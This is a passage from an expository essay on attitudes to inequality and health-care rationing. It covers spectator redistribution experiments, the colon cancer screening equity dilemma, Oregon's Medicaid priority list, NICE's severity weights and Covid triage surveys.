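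Some people do redistribute less when transfers lose money. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, gave a similar task to 271 MBA students at Cornell University. In the students' first decisions, the average Gini was 0.43 when luck determined earnings, and 0.21 higher when a transfer lost half its value. That increase is about as large as the effect of merit among the American public. The experiment can therefore detect concern about waste, and most members of the public seem to have had little of it. The students also accepted more inequality in general than representative American samples, whose average Gini is 0.29 under luck. 44% of the students fitted none of the three fairness views. Many of these gave lottery winners more than losers, but less than they gave better performers.

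### Sixty countries

In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, spectators could choose a Gini of 0.33 when redistribution was free but not when it was costly, which makes the two conditions harder to compare. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) removed this difference in a much larger experiment, with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Spectators could leave the $6 alone, equalise, or choose a division in between with a Gini of 0.5, which was $4.50 and $1.50 if redistribution was free and $3.60 and $1.20 if it was costly.

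In results that Almås and colleagues presented in 2020, merit raised the average Gini across all the countries by 0.26, and cost raised it by 0.05. With so many participants, even the smaller effect of cost was clearly above zero. People accepted more inequality because of the cost in about a third of the countries.

Countries differed mostly in how much inequality from luck people accepted. Norwegians accepted the least inequality from lotteries and Chinese participants the most, and most people in China and India did not redistribute lottery winnings, according to a 2026 press release, AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*. Whether earnings came from merit or luck mattered least in these two countries and most in Canada and Australia. Richer countries tend to have a larger share of meritocrats (its correlation with the logarithm of national income per person is 0.62). Meritocracy may therefore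 be more of a Western view than a universal one, and any evolutionary theory of fairness has to account for this variation between countries.

People in different cultures may not have been judging the same case. Tungodden said in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that people in some cultures have no concept of luck and believe everything happens for a reason. A spectator who thinks the winner was meant to win may not regard the lottery as arbitrary.

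National averages also obscure large disagreements within countries, as Bechert and Osberg (2026) emphasise in *Great Plains, Few Peaks*, their work on beliefs about fair pay. In the two-country experiment, the average Gini across all conditions was 0.51 for American conservatives and 0.40 for other Americans, compared with 0.32 for Norwegian conservatives and 0.19 for other Norwegians. Even Norwegian conservatives therefore accepted less inequality than Americans who were not conservative.

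### Unfairness or inequality?

In *Why People Prefer Unequal Societies* (2017), the psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom argue that people object to unfairness, not inequality. They point out that the distribution of wealth people describe as ideal is unequal. They write in the abstract, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, that there is "no evidence that people are bothered by economic inequality itself".

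Participants in many laboratory studies prefer equal shares, which seems to contradict Starmans, Sheskin and Bloom. But the recipients in these studies have often done nothing to earn the money. *Attitudes to inequality* explains that egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians would all divide such a windfall equally, so these studies cannot distinguish a preference for equality from a preference for fairness. The spectator experiment can distinguish them, and its results largely support Starmans, Sheskin and Bloom. More than half of Americans divided lottery winnings equally, but only 15% divided the money equally when one worker had performed better.

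The results fit less well with a claim that Steven Pinker, quoted in *Revealed Preference* (2025), has drawn from their article. He says people consider it fair for the winners of an impartial lottery, among others, to have a larger share. Most spectators in both the United States and Norway took money from lottery winners. However, the workers had not agreed to a lottery, and people may be more willing to respect the result of a gamble that both sides chose.

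The egalitarians are a problem for the article. Over a third of Norwegians divided the money equally, even though one worker had done better and they could have given that worker $4 or $5. Starmans, Sheskin and Bloom could answer that these spectators had other ideas about fairness. They knew which worker had been more productive but not by how much, and might have thought a small difference did not justify higher pay. They might also have regarded talent as a kind of luck. Still, it seems more plausible that at least some of them disliked inequality itself.

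The main reply is about what "equality" means. In the discussion of *The poverty of psychology* (2017), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, one reader took the complaint to be that the article equates equality with equal incomes. Political philosophers often mean something else. Luck egalitarians, for example, object to inequalities that come from bad luck but not to those that come from choice. Chris Bertram added that the philosopher Cohen might, for the sake of equality, give someone $50 more to compensate for an arduous job. A meritocrat who equalises lottery winnings and rewards hard work may then be an egalitarian of a different kind. This reply weakens the article's challenge to egalitarian philosophy, but it is not evidence against the findings about what people choose. It also doesn't make those choices more utilitarian, since luck egalitarians also care where an advantage came from.

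### When circumstances discourage effort

Luck and merit are easy to separate in these experiments, but in ordinary life luck also affects how hard people work. A child who expects no reward for studying may not study. In *Shallow Meritocracy*, Andre (2025) tested whether people take this into account in a series of experiments with about 9,000 American respondents.

In the main experiment, two workers did the same task, but chance determined which one earned 50 cents for each piece of work and which earned 10 cents. Some workers did not know their rate until they had finished, so they had the same incentive to work. Others knew from the start, and those on the high rate did about three times as much as those on the low rate. The spectators who divided the earnings knew all of this.

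A spectator who wants to reward people for their choices and not their circumstances should be more generous to the low-paid worker if that worker knew the rate and worked less because of it. But for the same amounts of work, spectators on average divided the money in the same way whether or not the workers had known their rates. Andre could rule out an increase of 0.8 percentage points or more in the low-paid worker's share.

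Ignorance of how the rates affected effort does not explain this. When Andre asked spectators about the effect, they slightly overestimated it, and drawing their attention to it just before the decision made no difference. But they gave their own low-paid worker more when they learned that this worker would have done more at the high rate. Without such evidence, they judged workers by the work they had actually done.

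Even with full information, many people would not correct for unequal circumstances. Andre estimates that 28% of participants want to reward the choices workers would have made in equal circumstances, while 40% want to reward their actual choices. The rest are about equally divided between libertarians and egalitarians. Respondents also judged invented cases, including one about a Black employee who did not work hard for a promotion because racial discrimination made it impossible to get. Although 81% thought the circumstances unfair, 96% thought the unequal outcome fair. People face the same question of responsibility when they judge patients whose habits contributed to their illness.

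*Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (2022) similarly found that spectators redistributed less when luck gave one worker a better opportunity than when it decided the result directly. Unequal opportunities make it harder to tell whether the winner performed better, and spectators seem to give winners the benefit of the doubt.

People may still want opportunities to be more equal from the start. In research summarised in IPSP's *Value in equality* (2025), 38.7% of respondents wanted to redistribute initial opportunities, while 35.2% wanted no redistribution. These answers are compatible with Andre's results, because someone can support better schools for poor children and still refuse to pay an adult for work she would have done if she had gone to a better school.

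A utilitarian would not side with either of Andre's groups of meritocrats, because the work is already over.

### Paying for work that is already done

The usual utilitarian reason for rewarding performance is that it encourages people to work. This cannot justify the spectators' choices in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*. The workers had finished before they heard that there would be a payment for each assignment, and spectators knew this. The workers also did not find out who had originally received the $6, so they could learn little from the final payment about whether effort pays. Spectators rewarded the more productive worker anyway. The other experiments are less decisive. Preuss and colleagues' workers knew beforehand that their pay would depend partly on performance, so a utilitarian might reward the winner to maintain people's trust in such arrangements.

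Another possible justification is that higher pay makes up for tiring or unpleasant work. Andre proposed an experiment on this idea in 2023. The idea would explain why people give more to someone who tried harder, but not why a utilitarian should, because past tiredness usually does not increase the good that a dollar does now. In any case, the American and Norwegian spectators knew only who had produced more, not who had tried harder.

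A utilitarian can still defend the rule while admitting that it does no good in the experiment. Children who learn to reward good work will usually promote welfare, and on Hare's theory they should feel that not doing so is wrong. As adults, they might then reward a stranger for a finished job that nobody had promised to pay for. The way Norwegian children's views change with age is compatible with this. In fifth grade, most favour equal shares whatever the workers have done, but from seventh grade onwards most are meritocrats. Schooling or brain maturation could explain the change.

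Andre's results also fit the rule that an employer who wants to encourage work has to pay people for what they do. Paying them for what they would have done in better circumstances gives them no reason to do more. The 40% who reward actual choices follow this rule even when they know how circumstances affected the worker.

The rule does not explain why people cared so little about cost. Someone who rewards performance because she wants more wealth in the world should object when a third of the money disappears. She would ignore the loss only if she had learned to reward performance without learning why, as the idea of an overgeneralised rule suggests. Researchers could test this by telling some spectators that their decision cannot affect anyone's effort and asking them to reconsider. Almås and colleagues gave spectators enough facts to work this out, but did not point it out to them.

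## A cancer test for everyone or a better test for half

When redistribution was costly, most spectators in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* gave up $2 to make two workers' pay equal. In a questionnaire, many people will also give up lives to treat everyone alike. *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints* (Ubel, DeKay and colleagues, 1996) described a government with a fixed budget for screening people at low risk of colon cancer. Test 2 costs more than Test 1 but finds more early cancers. The government can afford Test 1 for everyone, which would prevent 1,000 deaths, or Test 2 for half the people, which would prevent 1,100 and is therefore more cost-effective.

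The respondents were prospective jurors in Philadelphia, medical ethicists, and experts in medical decision making, a field whose members often carry out cost-effectiveness analyses. Fifty-six percent of the jurors, 53% of the ethicists and 41% of the experts chose Test 1.

Most of those who chose the test for everyone gave equity as their reason. A smaller number thought that offering a test to only half the population was politically impossible, or that 100 lives were too small a gain to justify doing so. A utilitarian could accept the political reason, since a programme that legislators reject saves no lives, but a gain of 100 lives is too small only if something else outweighs it.

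Declining marginal utility complicates most questions about income, but it does little to justify the majority's choice here, because nothing in the question suggests that a life saved by Test 2 is worth less than a life saved by Test 1.

Li, Wong and colleagues (2017), in *Attitudes on cost-effectiveness and equity*, asked 881 people at medical institutions in Greater Boston the same question. Among medical students, 36% chose Test 1, compared with 44% of residents (doctors in specialist training) and 53% of practising physicians. Li and colleagues had expected the opposite trend, because earlier research linked medical training with a loss of idealism and empathy. Students' choices did not vary with their year of study, and physicians' choices did not vary with their age, so a gradual change over a career seems unlikely. Taking responsibility for patients might change people's views, but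 the trend could also reflect who replied, since 63% of the students answered, compared with 27% of the residents and 35% of the physicians. In all three groups, women were more likely than men to choose Test 1.

### When neither test can reach everyone

Ubel, Baron, Nash and Asch (2000) kept the numbers of lives saved at 1,000 and 1,100 but changed how many people could have each test. Each version went to a different, randomly selected group of respondents, as Ubel explains in *Outside the operating room*. The last column of the table shows the number of pairs, among every 100 people, in which only one person gets the test.

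| Coverage, Test 1 / Test 2 | Respondents choosing Test 1 | Unequal pairs, Test 1 / Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 50% | 56% | 0 / 2,500 |
| 90% / 40% | 27% | 900 / 2,400 |
| 50% / 25% | 28% | 2,500 / 1,875 |

Suppose a respondent would give up a fixed number of lives for each extra percentage point of the population that gets a test. In the original version, choosing Test 1 reaches 50 points more of the population but gives up 100 lives, so she chooses it if she would give up more than two lives per point. When the tests reach 90% and 40%, the gap is still 50 points and Test 1 still gives up 100 lives, so she should give the same answer. Yet support for Test 1 fell by half. The version where the tests reach 50% and 25% is weaker evidence, because the gap is only 25 points and choosing Test 1 means giving up four lives per point.

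The answers also do not fit a dislike of every case in which one person gets a test and another goes without. A respondent with that dislike would have less reason to choose Test 1 at 90% coverage than at 100%, and none at 50%, when it creates more unequal pairs than Test 2. Yet support was almost the same at 90% and 50%, although Test 1 was much more equal than Test 2 at 90% and less equal at 50%. Many of those who favoured Test 1 in the original version seem to have done so only because it covered everyone.

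Some people may have chosen Test 1 for other reasons, such as thinking 100 lives too few to matter or doubting the figures. Even slight doubt could be enough, since Test 2 would save only 990 people, fewer than Test 1, if it prevented 10% fewer deaths than promised. But people had the same reasons to choose Test 1 in every version. Only about a quarter of respondents chose it when coverage was incomplete, so these reasons probably explain no more than half of its original support.

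Whether a programme covers everyone depends on whom one counts. If it covers everyone in one state and an equally large state joins without adding money, coverage falls to half, though nothing has changed for the people in the first state. Ubel, Baron and Asch (2001), in *Preference for Equity As a Framing Effect*, varied the order of the questions and whether the people in their scenarios lived in the same state. They again found a stronger preference for equity when the more widely available test covered everyone than when it covered half.

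The order of the questions strongly affected the answers. Ubel describes a further study in which respondents first saw the original choice, set in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. As usual, 60% chose Test 1. They then learned that enrolment had doubled, so that Test 1 could reach only 50% and Test 2 only 25%. Almost nobody changed their mind, although most people who saw those percentages first preferred Test 2. Respondents who had just chosen the fairer option may not have wanted to abandon it.

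Ubel calls such preferences "disturbingly arbitrary" and argues that cost-effectiveness is the most rational and ethical way to set limits on care. In 1996, he and his colleagues were more sympathetic to the majority, and doubted that a health service could set priorities by cost-effectiveness without also considering equity. The later results show that people's answers depend on what they were asked before, but not which answer is mistaken. A defender of equality could argue that people understand what is at stake only after considering a programme that leaves nobody out.

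### Drawing lots for the better test

A government can use Test 2 without favouring anyone, by drawing lots. Suppose the programme has a million members. The table gives each person's chance of being saved by the test.

| | Test 1 for everyone | Test 2 by lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 1,000 in a million | 1,100 in a million |
| After the draw, if she wins | 1,000 in a million | 2,200 in a million |
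| After the draw, if she loses | 1,000 in a million | 0 |

Before the draw, everyone has an equal chance of being saved by testing under either plan. That chance is 10% higher with Test 2, whatever the size of the population. Someone who cared only about surviving, and did not know whether she would win the draw, would choose the lottery for Test 2.

The argument relies on ex ante equality, which is equality of chances before an uncertain outcome is known. Ex post equality is equality of results afterwards. Keller and Sarin studied both in a 1988 experiment that Baron describes. They asked people to compare three options for two people:

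1. Person 1 dies and person 2 lives.
2. There is a 50% chance that only person 1 dies and a 50% chance that only person 2 dies.
3. There is a 50% chance that both die and a 50% chance that both live.

On average one person dies under each option, so a simple utilitarian calculation ranks them equally. Respondents preferred option 2 to option 1, which gives the two people unequal chances, and preferred option 3 to option 2, which guarantees unequal results. Baron notes that a utilitarian could justify this order by taking emotions into account, because option 2 leaves both people some hope and option 3 leaves no survivor to grieve.

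People don't always want to share a risk in this way. *Equity and Public Risk* compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a population with a small independent risk of death for each member. Most respondents' answers suggested that they cared more about avoiding the chance of many deaths than about spreading risk equally.

Neither equality of chances nor equality of outcomes clearly favours Test 1. The lottery gives everyone the same chance beforehand. In the end, some people die of colon cancer and others don't under either plan, but 100 fewer die with Test 2. Test 1 is more equal only in between, after the draw and before anyone knows whom the test will save.

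In *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, the philosopher Bovens concludes that it is not irrational to focus on that middle stage, after the draw. Supporters of Test 2 can say that everyone would have agreed to the lottery beforehand, but nobody was asked, and Bovens doubts that hypothetical consent can justify the unequal chances that follow.

Bovens illustrates this with a disease that 70% of people survive without treatment. A cheap drug given to everyone raises survival to 80%, while an expensive drug given to half the population raises their survival to slightly over 90%. He measures aversion to unequal chances with a number, *α*, like the one economists use for income. By his formula, someone with an *α* of 0.5 would prefer the cheap drug unless the expensive one raised its recipients' survival above about 90.7%.

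This defence works less well for colon cancer screening, because the differences in survival are so small. Suppose that 5,000 of the million people would die of colon cancer without a test. With Test 1, everyone has a 99.60% chance of avoiding that death. After a lottery for Test 2, the winners have a 99.72% chance and the losers 99.50%. *α* would have to be about 165, far above the usual estimates for income, for so small an inequality to outweigh 100 lives. Even if the population were only 100,000, with the same number of deaths, *α* would have to be about 16. Most people who choose Test 1 therefore seem to care about who gets a test, and are probably not comparing chances of survival.

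Baron suggests that people might make this substitution because they learned a rule for sharing goods equally without learning its justification. In his example, an uncle can give each of his two nephews one lottery ticket or give one nephew ten, and neither will ever find out. Many people would think it wrong to give one nephew ten, although that makes a win more likely. Declining marginal utility is a reason to share winnings equally, but not chances, since raising someone's chance of survival from 1% to 2% is worth as much as raising it from 0% to 1%.

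An overgeneralised rule of this kind could also explain why support for Test 1 fell so sharply. Respondents can use "give everyone the same" to choose between the tests only when one of them can reach everybody. When some people must go without whichever test is chosen, respondents may count lives instead.

If people objected to Test 2 mainly because they feared unfair selection, a lottery should reassure them. The wording of the 1996 scenario that Li and colleagues used does not explain how the government would choose the lucky half, and some of their respondents worried about this. Perneger, Martin and Bovier (2002), in *Physicians’ Attitudes toward Health Care Rationing*, tested the idea in a mail survey of 1,184 physicians in Geneva. Each physician read that recipients of the better test would be chosen by lottery, in order of arrival, or by medical associations. Overall, only 26% preferred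 the better test for half the population, and support was lowest with the lottery:

| How people get the better test | Physicians choosing it |
|---|---|
| Lottery | 14% |
| First come, first served | 26% |
| Selection by medical associations | 39% |

Equal chances clearly did not persuade many of the physicians. They may have expected their associations to pick the patients who would benefit most, even though the better test saved 1,100 lives in every version. They may also have thought it irresponsible to leave a medical decision to chance.

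People's views may also depend on when they consider the lottery. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, an experiment by Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, participants most commonly chose the option fair ex ante when they decided before the uncertainty was resolved, then switched to the one fair ex post when they decided afterwards. Ubel's respondents read that half the people could have Test 2 and half could not. Many may have pictured the losers after the draw, when the lottery's equal chances no longer seem to matter.

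### Could the less effective test do more good?

A utilitarian should also count the effects of leaving people out. They may resent it or lose trust in the health service, and some may stop using it. Even small harms of this kind could outweigh the benefit of the 100 additional lives that Test 2 saves. If each person saved lives another 15 years, the additional 100 lives amount to 1,500 years. In a programme of a million people, Test 2 leaves out 500,000, so the gain is equivalent to about one day of life for each person left out. If being left out harms them by more than the value of that day on average, Test 1 produces more well-being.

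The loss to them might be small. Test 1 would have given each of them only a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding death from colon cancer, and a fair lottery may cause less resentment than selection by officials. Resentment also cannot easily explain the follow-up results. When Test 1 reaches 90% of people and Test 2 reaches 40%, Test 2 again leaves out 500,000 more people than Test 1, and the few who miss Test 1 might mind being left out more because nearly everyone else has it.

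Solidarity fits the collapse better. A programme that includes everyone may express equal membership of a community, and people with political influence have a reason to protect a service they use themselves. A programme for 90% of people loses at least the first of these advantages. On this view, reducing coverage from 100% to 90% removes more than a tenth of the value of including everyone, and some of that value may be well-being that the count of lives omits. But solidarity does not explain why people stayed with Test 1 after enrolment doubled, when half the members would go without it.

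## Priority for severe illness in Oregon and England

Governments also have to choose between covering more people and paying for more care. In 1987, Oregon's legislature tried to save money by ending Medicaid payments for most organ transplants. Medicaid then refused to pay for a bone-marrow transplant for Coby Howard, a boy with leukaemia, and a public outcry followed. The legislature responded with a plan to offer Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty line but cover fewer treatments (Baker 1999, *Cost-Effectiveness Articles*). The number of people eligible would rise from 130,000 to 210,000, and officials would use cost-effectiveness to decide which treatments to cover.

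### Oregon's list

A state commission estimated the cost-effectiveness of about 1,600 combinations of a condition and a treatment. It rated the quality of life in each possible outcome on the QALY scale, using surveys of what people thought of life in various conditions. Weighting the outcomes by their probabilities, with and without the treatment, gave the average improvement in quality of life. The commission then calculated:

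Cost per QALY = cost of treatment ÷ (average improvement in quality of life × years it lasts)

Treatments with the lowest cost per QALY went to the top of the list. The state would pay for treatments in that order until the money ran out.

The first list, in 1990, caused outrage. The physician David Hadorn gave these examples in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991):

| Rank | Treatment | Cost | Improvement in quality of life | Years | QALYs gained |
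|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 371 | Capping a tooth | $38 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 372 | Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | 34 |
| 376 | Splints for a jaw-joint disorder | $99 | 0.16 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 377 | Surgery for appendicitis | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | 47 |

Ectopic pregnancy and appendicitis can kill, but Oregon's commission ranked surgery for each just below a minor treatment. All four treatments cost about $120 per QALY. For the price of one appendectomy, Oregon could cap about 150 teeth, which by the commission's figures would produce 48 QALYs, one more than the appendectomy.

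The commission started again, this time sorting treatments into categories and ranking the categories first. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came top, followed by maternity care, then treatments that prevent death without full recovery. Treatments that bring little or no improvement came last. The commissioners also moved treatments whose positions seemed unreasonable. The final list of February 1991 took little account of cost.

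Legislators agreed to pay for the first 587 of 709 treatments, which left out surgery for a slipped disc, the next on the list, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. The federal government rejected the plan the next year, mainly because it would have discriminated against disabled people, according to HHS's *Medicaid* (1992). Oregon won approval in 1993 and began using its list in 1994. By then little was left of the original idea. The Incidental Economist's *Blindly applying cost effectiveness to coverage decisions is dumb* summarises research by Oberlander and colleagues, which found that Oregon excluded very few services and saved about 2%.

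### Rescue or bad data?

Hadorn blamed the failure of the first list on the "rule of rescue", the bioethicist Albert Jonsen's 1986 term for the duty people feel to save identifiable people in peril. Cost-effectiveness analysis can count against a rescue if the state could buy the same amount of health more cheaply elsewhere. Hadorn argued that people will not accept this as a reason to stand by while someone they can see is dying.

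The economist Thomas Schelling had described a similar tendency in 1968. If a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation, he wrote, strangers will mail many small donations. But few people will be upset to hear that without a new tax, hospitals will deteriorate and slightly more patients will die. A utilitarian gives equal value to an identified life, like the girl's, and to each of the patients' lives, which are called statistical because nobody knows who will die.

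The rule of rescue explains the outcry over Coby Howard better than the outrage over the list. The list named conditions rather than people, so future patients with appendicitis were no more identifiable than those with bad teeth. Readers may have pictured one patient with each condition and compared the two. They may also have thought that saving anyone's life matters more than treating any number of teeth.

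David Eddy, a physician and an expert on cost-effectiveness, asked in 1991 whether the method had failed. By Baker's account, he answered that an analysis is pointless if it can only confirm what people already believe, and that some critics had ignored costs. But he also found serious faults in Oregon's work, and so accepted part of Hadorn's explanation. The letter *Cost Containment in Oregon* lists these faults as errors in the cost data, imprecise definitions of health states, a misapplied method and the omission of things people value, including rescue.

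Small errors in the data could have had large effects on the ranking. The commission valued a year of chronic "pain, stiffness, weakness, numbness, or other discomfort" at 0.747, but that description fits both a mild ache and a crippling one. If capping a tooth improved a person's quality of life by 0.008 instead of 0.08, it would cost about $1,200 per QALY and rank far below an appendectomy.

However, better methods would not always have made the list more acceptable. Economists usually discount future health, counting each year a little less than the one before, but Oregon did not. At the 5% rate that Eddy used in a study of cancer screening, 48 years of benefit count as about 18. An appendectomy would then cost more than twice as much per QALY as a tooth cap.

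*Individual Utilities Are Inconsistent with Rationing Choices* (1996), by Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues, also suggests that accurate data would not have been enough. Participants rated how bad various conditions were, and also judged how many cures of one condition would do as much good as a given number of cures of another. In these comparisons, they gave far more importance to saving lives and treating severe conditions than their ratings implied. The ratings may have been inaccurate, though. People would find it hard to say whether a sore knee takes away 2% of the value of a year or 0.02%, but the answer changes the number of sore knees that equal one death by a factor of a hundred.

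### Many small harms against a few large ones

Suppose doctors can save twenty people from a moderate harm or five people from a large one. A utilitarian saves the five if the large harm is more than four times as bad as the moderate one, and the twenty if it is less than that. Someone who chooses the five may think the large harm is more than four times as bad, so the choice alone is weak evidence that they are departing from welfare maximisation.

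Asking at what number people would change their minds is more informative. The Norwegian health economist Erik Nord used this method, which he called the person trade-off, in a series of studies in the 1990s. Respondents say how many people would have to receive one benefit for it to be as valuable as giving another benefit to a fixed number of people. If the large harm is exactly four times as bad as the moderate one, a utilitarian would consider saving five people from the large harm equivalent to saving 20 from the moderate one. A respondent who answers 34 gives the large harm 1.7 times as much weight as the utilitarian does.

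Some people might say that no number of small harms can outweigh a severe one. They are refusing to add up small harms more than they are giving extra weight to large ones. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends this refusal in extreme cases. In his example, Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks Jones should be rescued however many viewers there are, while a utilitarian has to accept that the loss to enough viewers would outweigh his pain.

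### England's severity weights

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new treatments the National Health Service (NHS) must fund. It assesses treatments one at a time, comparing each one's cost per QALY gained with an acceptable range, whereas Oregon had hoped to rank all treatments by cost per QALY. In April 2026, after a government decision, the range rose from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY gained. NICE expects the increase to let it approve three to five more medicines a year.

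Since 2022, NICE has also given extra weight to health gains for people with severe conditions. It measures severity by the health that patients can expect to lose in future under current care, in two ways:

- Absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs they lose, compared with people of the same age and sex in the general population.
- Proportional shortfall is that loss divided by the QALYs that the general population can expect.

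NICE discounts future QALYs by 3.5% a year, then uses whichever measure gives the higher weight. The last column below shows the top of the 2026 range multiplied by the weight.

| Weight | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall | Equivalent upper limit per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.85 | Below 12 QALYs | £35,000 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to below 0.95 | 12 to below 18 QALYs | £42,000 |
| 1.7 | 0.95 or more | 18 QALYs or more | £59,500 |

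*Technical Support Document 23* (Wailoo, 2024) gives the example of a hypothetical group of patients with an average age of 62, a third of them women. Similar people in the general population can expect 11.96 discounted QALYs, while the patients can expect 6.03 with current care. Their absolute shortfall is 11.96 − 6.03 = 5.93 QALYs, and their proportional shortfall is 5.93 ÷ 11.96 = 0.50. Neither shortfall is large enough for their health gains to get extra weight.

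Now suppose a worse disease leaves the same group with only 0.5 QALYs. The absolute shortfall is 11.46, still too low for extra weight, but the proportional shortfall is 0.96, so each QALY counts as 1.7. A new drug that gives each patient one more QALY for £50,000 would be too expensive by the ordinary standard. With the weight, it costs about £29,400 per weighted QALY, which is within the range.

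These rules can treat the same proportional loss differently at different ages. In *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues calculate that five-year-olds can reach the 12-QALY cut-off even if they still expect more than 12.5 QALYs. They would get a weight of 1.2 for losing slightly less than half their future health, while the 62-year-olds in Wailoo's example get nothing extra for losing half of theirs. Proportional shortfall partly compensates for this. The Office of Health Economics (OHE, 2022) points out that it can rate old people's illness as severe, whereas absolute shortfall ranks them low however ill they are.

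Neither measure includes past illness. A patient who has been in pain since childhood gets no more weight than one with the same prospects who fell ill yesterday. A prioritarian who cares about how people's whole lives go would therefore want a different rule.

NICE chose the weights and their cut-offs to keep the average weight about the same as under its previous rule, rather than deriving them from a measurement of public values. The previous rule gave a weight of about 1.7 to life-extending treatments for people expected to live less than two years. Wailoo and colleagues found an average weight of 1.116 for decisions made before the change and 1.125 for those made afterwards.

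The weights have not changed in 2026, but NICE's method of valuing quality of life has. In August, NICE adopted values based on more recent research into the public's views (Lamb 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*). With the new values, the general population can expect 12.69 QALYs at 62, Wailoo's example age, so even a patient of that age can now just reach the absolute cut-off of 12. A larger study of public preferences could lead to new weights, but the study's final report is not due until the end of 2027 (NICE 2026, *Questions from the public*).

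NICE goes further for some very rare diseases. Its limit for these is £100,000 per QALY, and it gives more weight to larger gains, up to three times the normal weight for treatments that give each patient at least 30 QALYs. This favours large benefits to a few patients over small benefits to many. Thirty QALYs count as 90 if one patient gains them all, but as 30 if 30 patients gain one each.

### What the public wants

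In *Maximizing Health Benefits vs Egalitarianism* (1995), Nord and his colleagues reported that Australians gave very limited support to maximising health if this meant worse access to care for elderly people and for patients with little potential to improve.

A recent person trade-off survey suggests that the public may want to give the severely ill more priority than NICE does. *Is NICE Too Severe With Severity?* reports that a representative sample of 997 people in England and Wales set the cut-offs for "severe" and "very severe" conditions at average proportional shortfalls of about 50% and 65%, compared with NICE's 85% and 95%. In the trade-off questions, the value of a health gain rose with severity and levelled off at about 1.7 for shortfalls above 65%, according to OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*.

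According to *People willing to pay more for medicines to treat severe conditions* in Pharmacy Business, the drug industry's trade association commissioned and funded this study. Its members would benefit from more generous weights. That doesn't make the results wrong, but other researchers have reached different conclusions. In *Eliciting Societal Preferences for Weighting QALYs for Burden of Illness and End of Life* (2016), Rowen, Brazier and colleagues found that respondents mostly favoured patients who would gain more health and showed little support for extra weight based on the burden of illness.

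Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the questions are asked. Nord warned that person trade-off answers depend on how researchers frame the choice and which numbers they start with. The label also matters. NICE's review of its methods found stronger evidence of public support for prioritising "severe" diseases than for prioritising life-extending treatments at the "end of life", although the two labels cover many of the same treatments. In Wailoo and colleagues' sample of decisions made after the change, 21 of the 32 that received extra weight would have met the old end-of-life criteria.

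People's views can also change when they learn that giving some patients priority means less care for others. In 2025, NICE commissioned a public dialogue in which 30 people discussed severity over four workshops. Many accepted from the start that severe conditions deserved extra weight, because they wanted to help those in greatest need. Very few had realised that NHS funding does not rise when NICE approves a treatment, and that other patients therefore lose care. After learning this, many wanted NICE to use the weights infrequently and only for highly effective treatments. They were also unhappy that so many of the treatments given extra weight were for terminal cancers.

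Thirty people are too few to show what the public thinks, but they had ten hours to consider a question that most survey respondents answer in minutes. The Australian survey drew attention to the patients who would lose from maximising health, while NICE's dialogue drew attention to those who would lose from prioritising severity. In both cases, people were reluctant to support a policy after hearing who would lose from it. A single survey result is therefore a poor guide to how much total health people would give up.

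### How much of this can a utilitarian accept?

QALYs don't count the harm that severe illness does to families and neighbours. People can also be glad that someone else has been rescued, which *Cost Containment in Oregon* calls "vicarious utility". A utilitarian should count both. She could also support giving extra weight to severe illness if surveys underestimate how bad the worst health states are, because the weight would correct that error.

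NICE gives a different justification. For each treatment that qualifies for extra weight, NICE's manual requires estimates of the effect on the population's total health with and without the weight. NICE may approve a treatment even if the unweighted estimate shows a loss, because it sees "an ethical and moral rationale" for valuing these patients' gains more. This clearly departs from maximising health. Hare's reasons for relying on simple principles, haste and ignorance, cannot explain the departure, because NICE calculates the loss before accepting it.

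Each patient who receives the £50,000 drug gains one QALY, but other patients lose 1.43 if the NHS can produce a QALY elsewhere for £35,000, and two if it can do so for £25,000. The true loss may be greater. Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the NHS produced a QALY for about £13,000, in which case £50,000 would buy almost four. On that estimate, NICE also reduces total health when it approves treatments at £25,000 per QALY with no severity weight.

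To approve the drug, a utilitarian would need to find other benefits worth at least 0.43 QALYs per patient. The weight of 1.7 is a poor estimate of these benefits, because it is the same whether a patient has a large family or lives alone, and NICE's technical guidance excludes carers' quality of life from the severity calculation. The utilitarian would also have to count the effects on the carers and relatives of patients who lose treatment, which is difficult because NICE does not know who those patients are.

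## Allocating ventilators, organs and treatment between patients

Unlike NICE, a doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it can see who will go without treatment. The Covid-19 pandemic made such choices a real prospect in many countries, and psychologists used it to study triage, or deciding who gets treatment first when there is not enough for everyone. Most people maximise welfare in these choices, at least when the groups of patients differ only in number, even though those who go without treatment die. This suggests that people do not dislike maximising welfare in general.

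### Oxygen for one patient or for five

*Trolleys, Triage and Covid-19* (Kneer and Hannikainen, 2021) reports a study from April 2020 in which 906 Americans each read one of three cases. In each case, five coronavirus patients will die without a tank of oxygen, and saving them would lead to one other person's death. In the first, the tank is on its way to a different hospital, where a single patient needs it, and someone can redirect it to the five. In the second, the single patient is already using the tank, and someone would have to disconnect it. In the third, a frail worker can fetch the tank but will probably catch the virus and die.

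87% of those who read about redirecting the tank said it should go to the five. Smaller majorities favoured saving more lives when that meant disconnecting the patient (60%) or sending the worker (62%).

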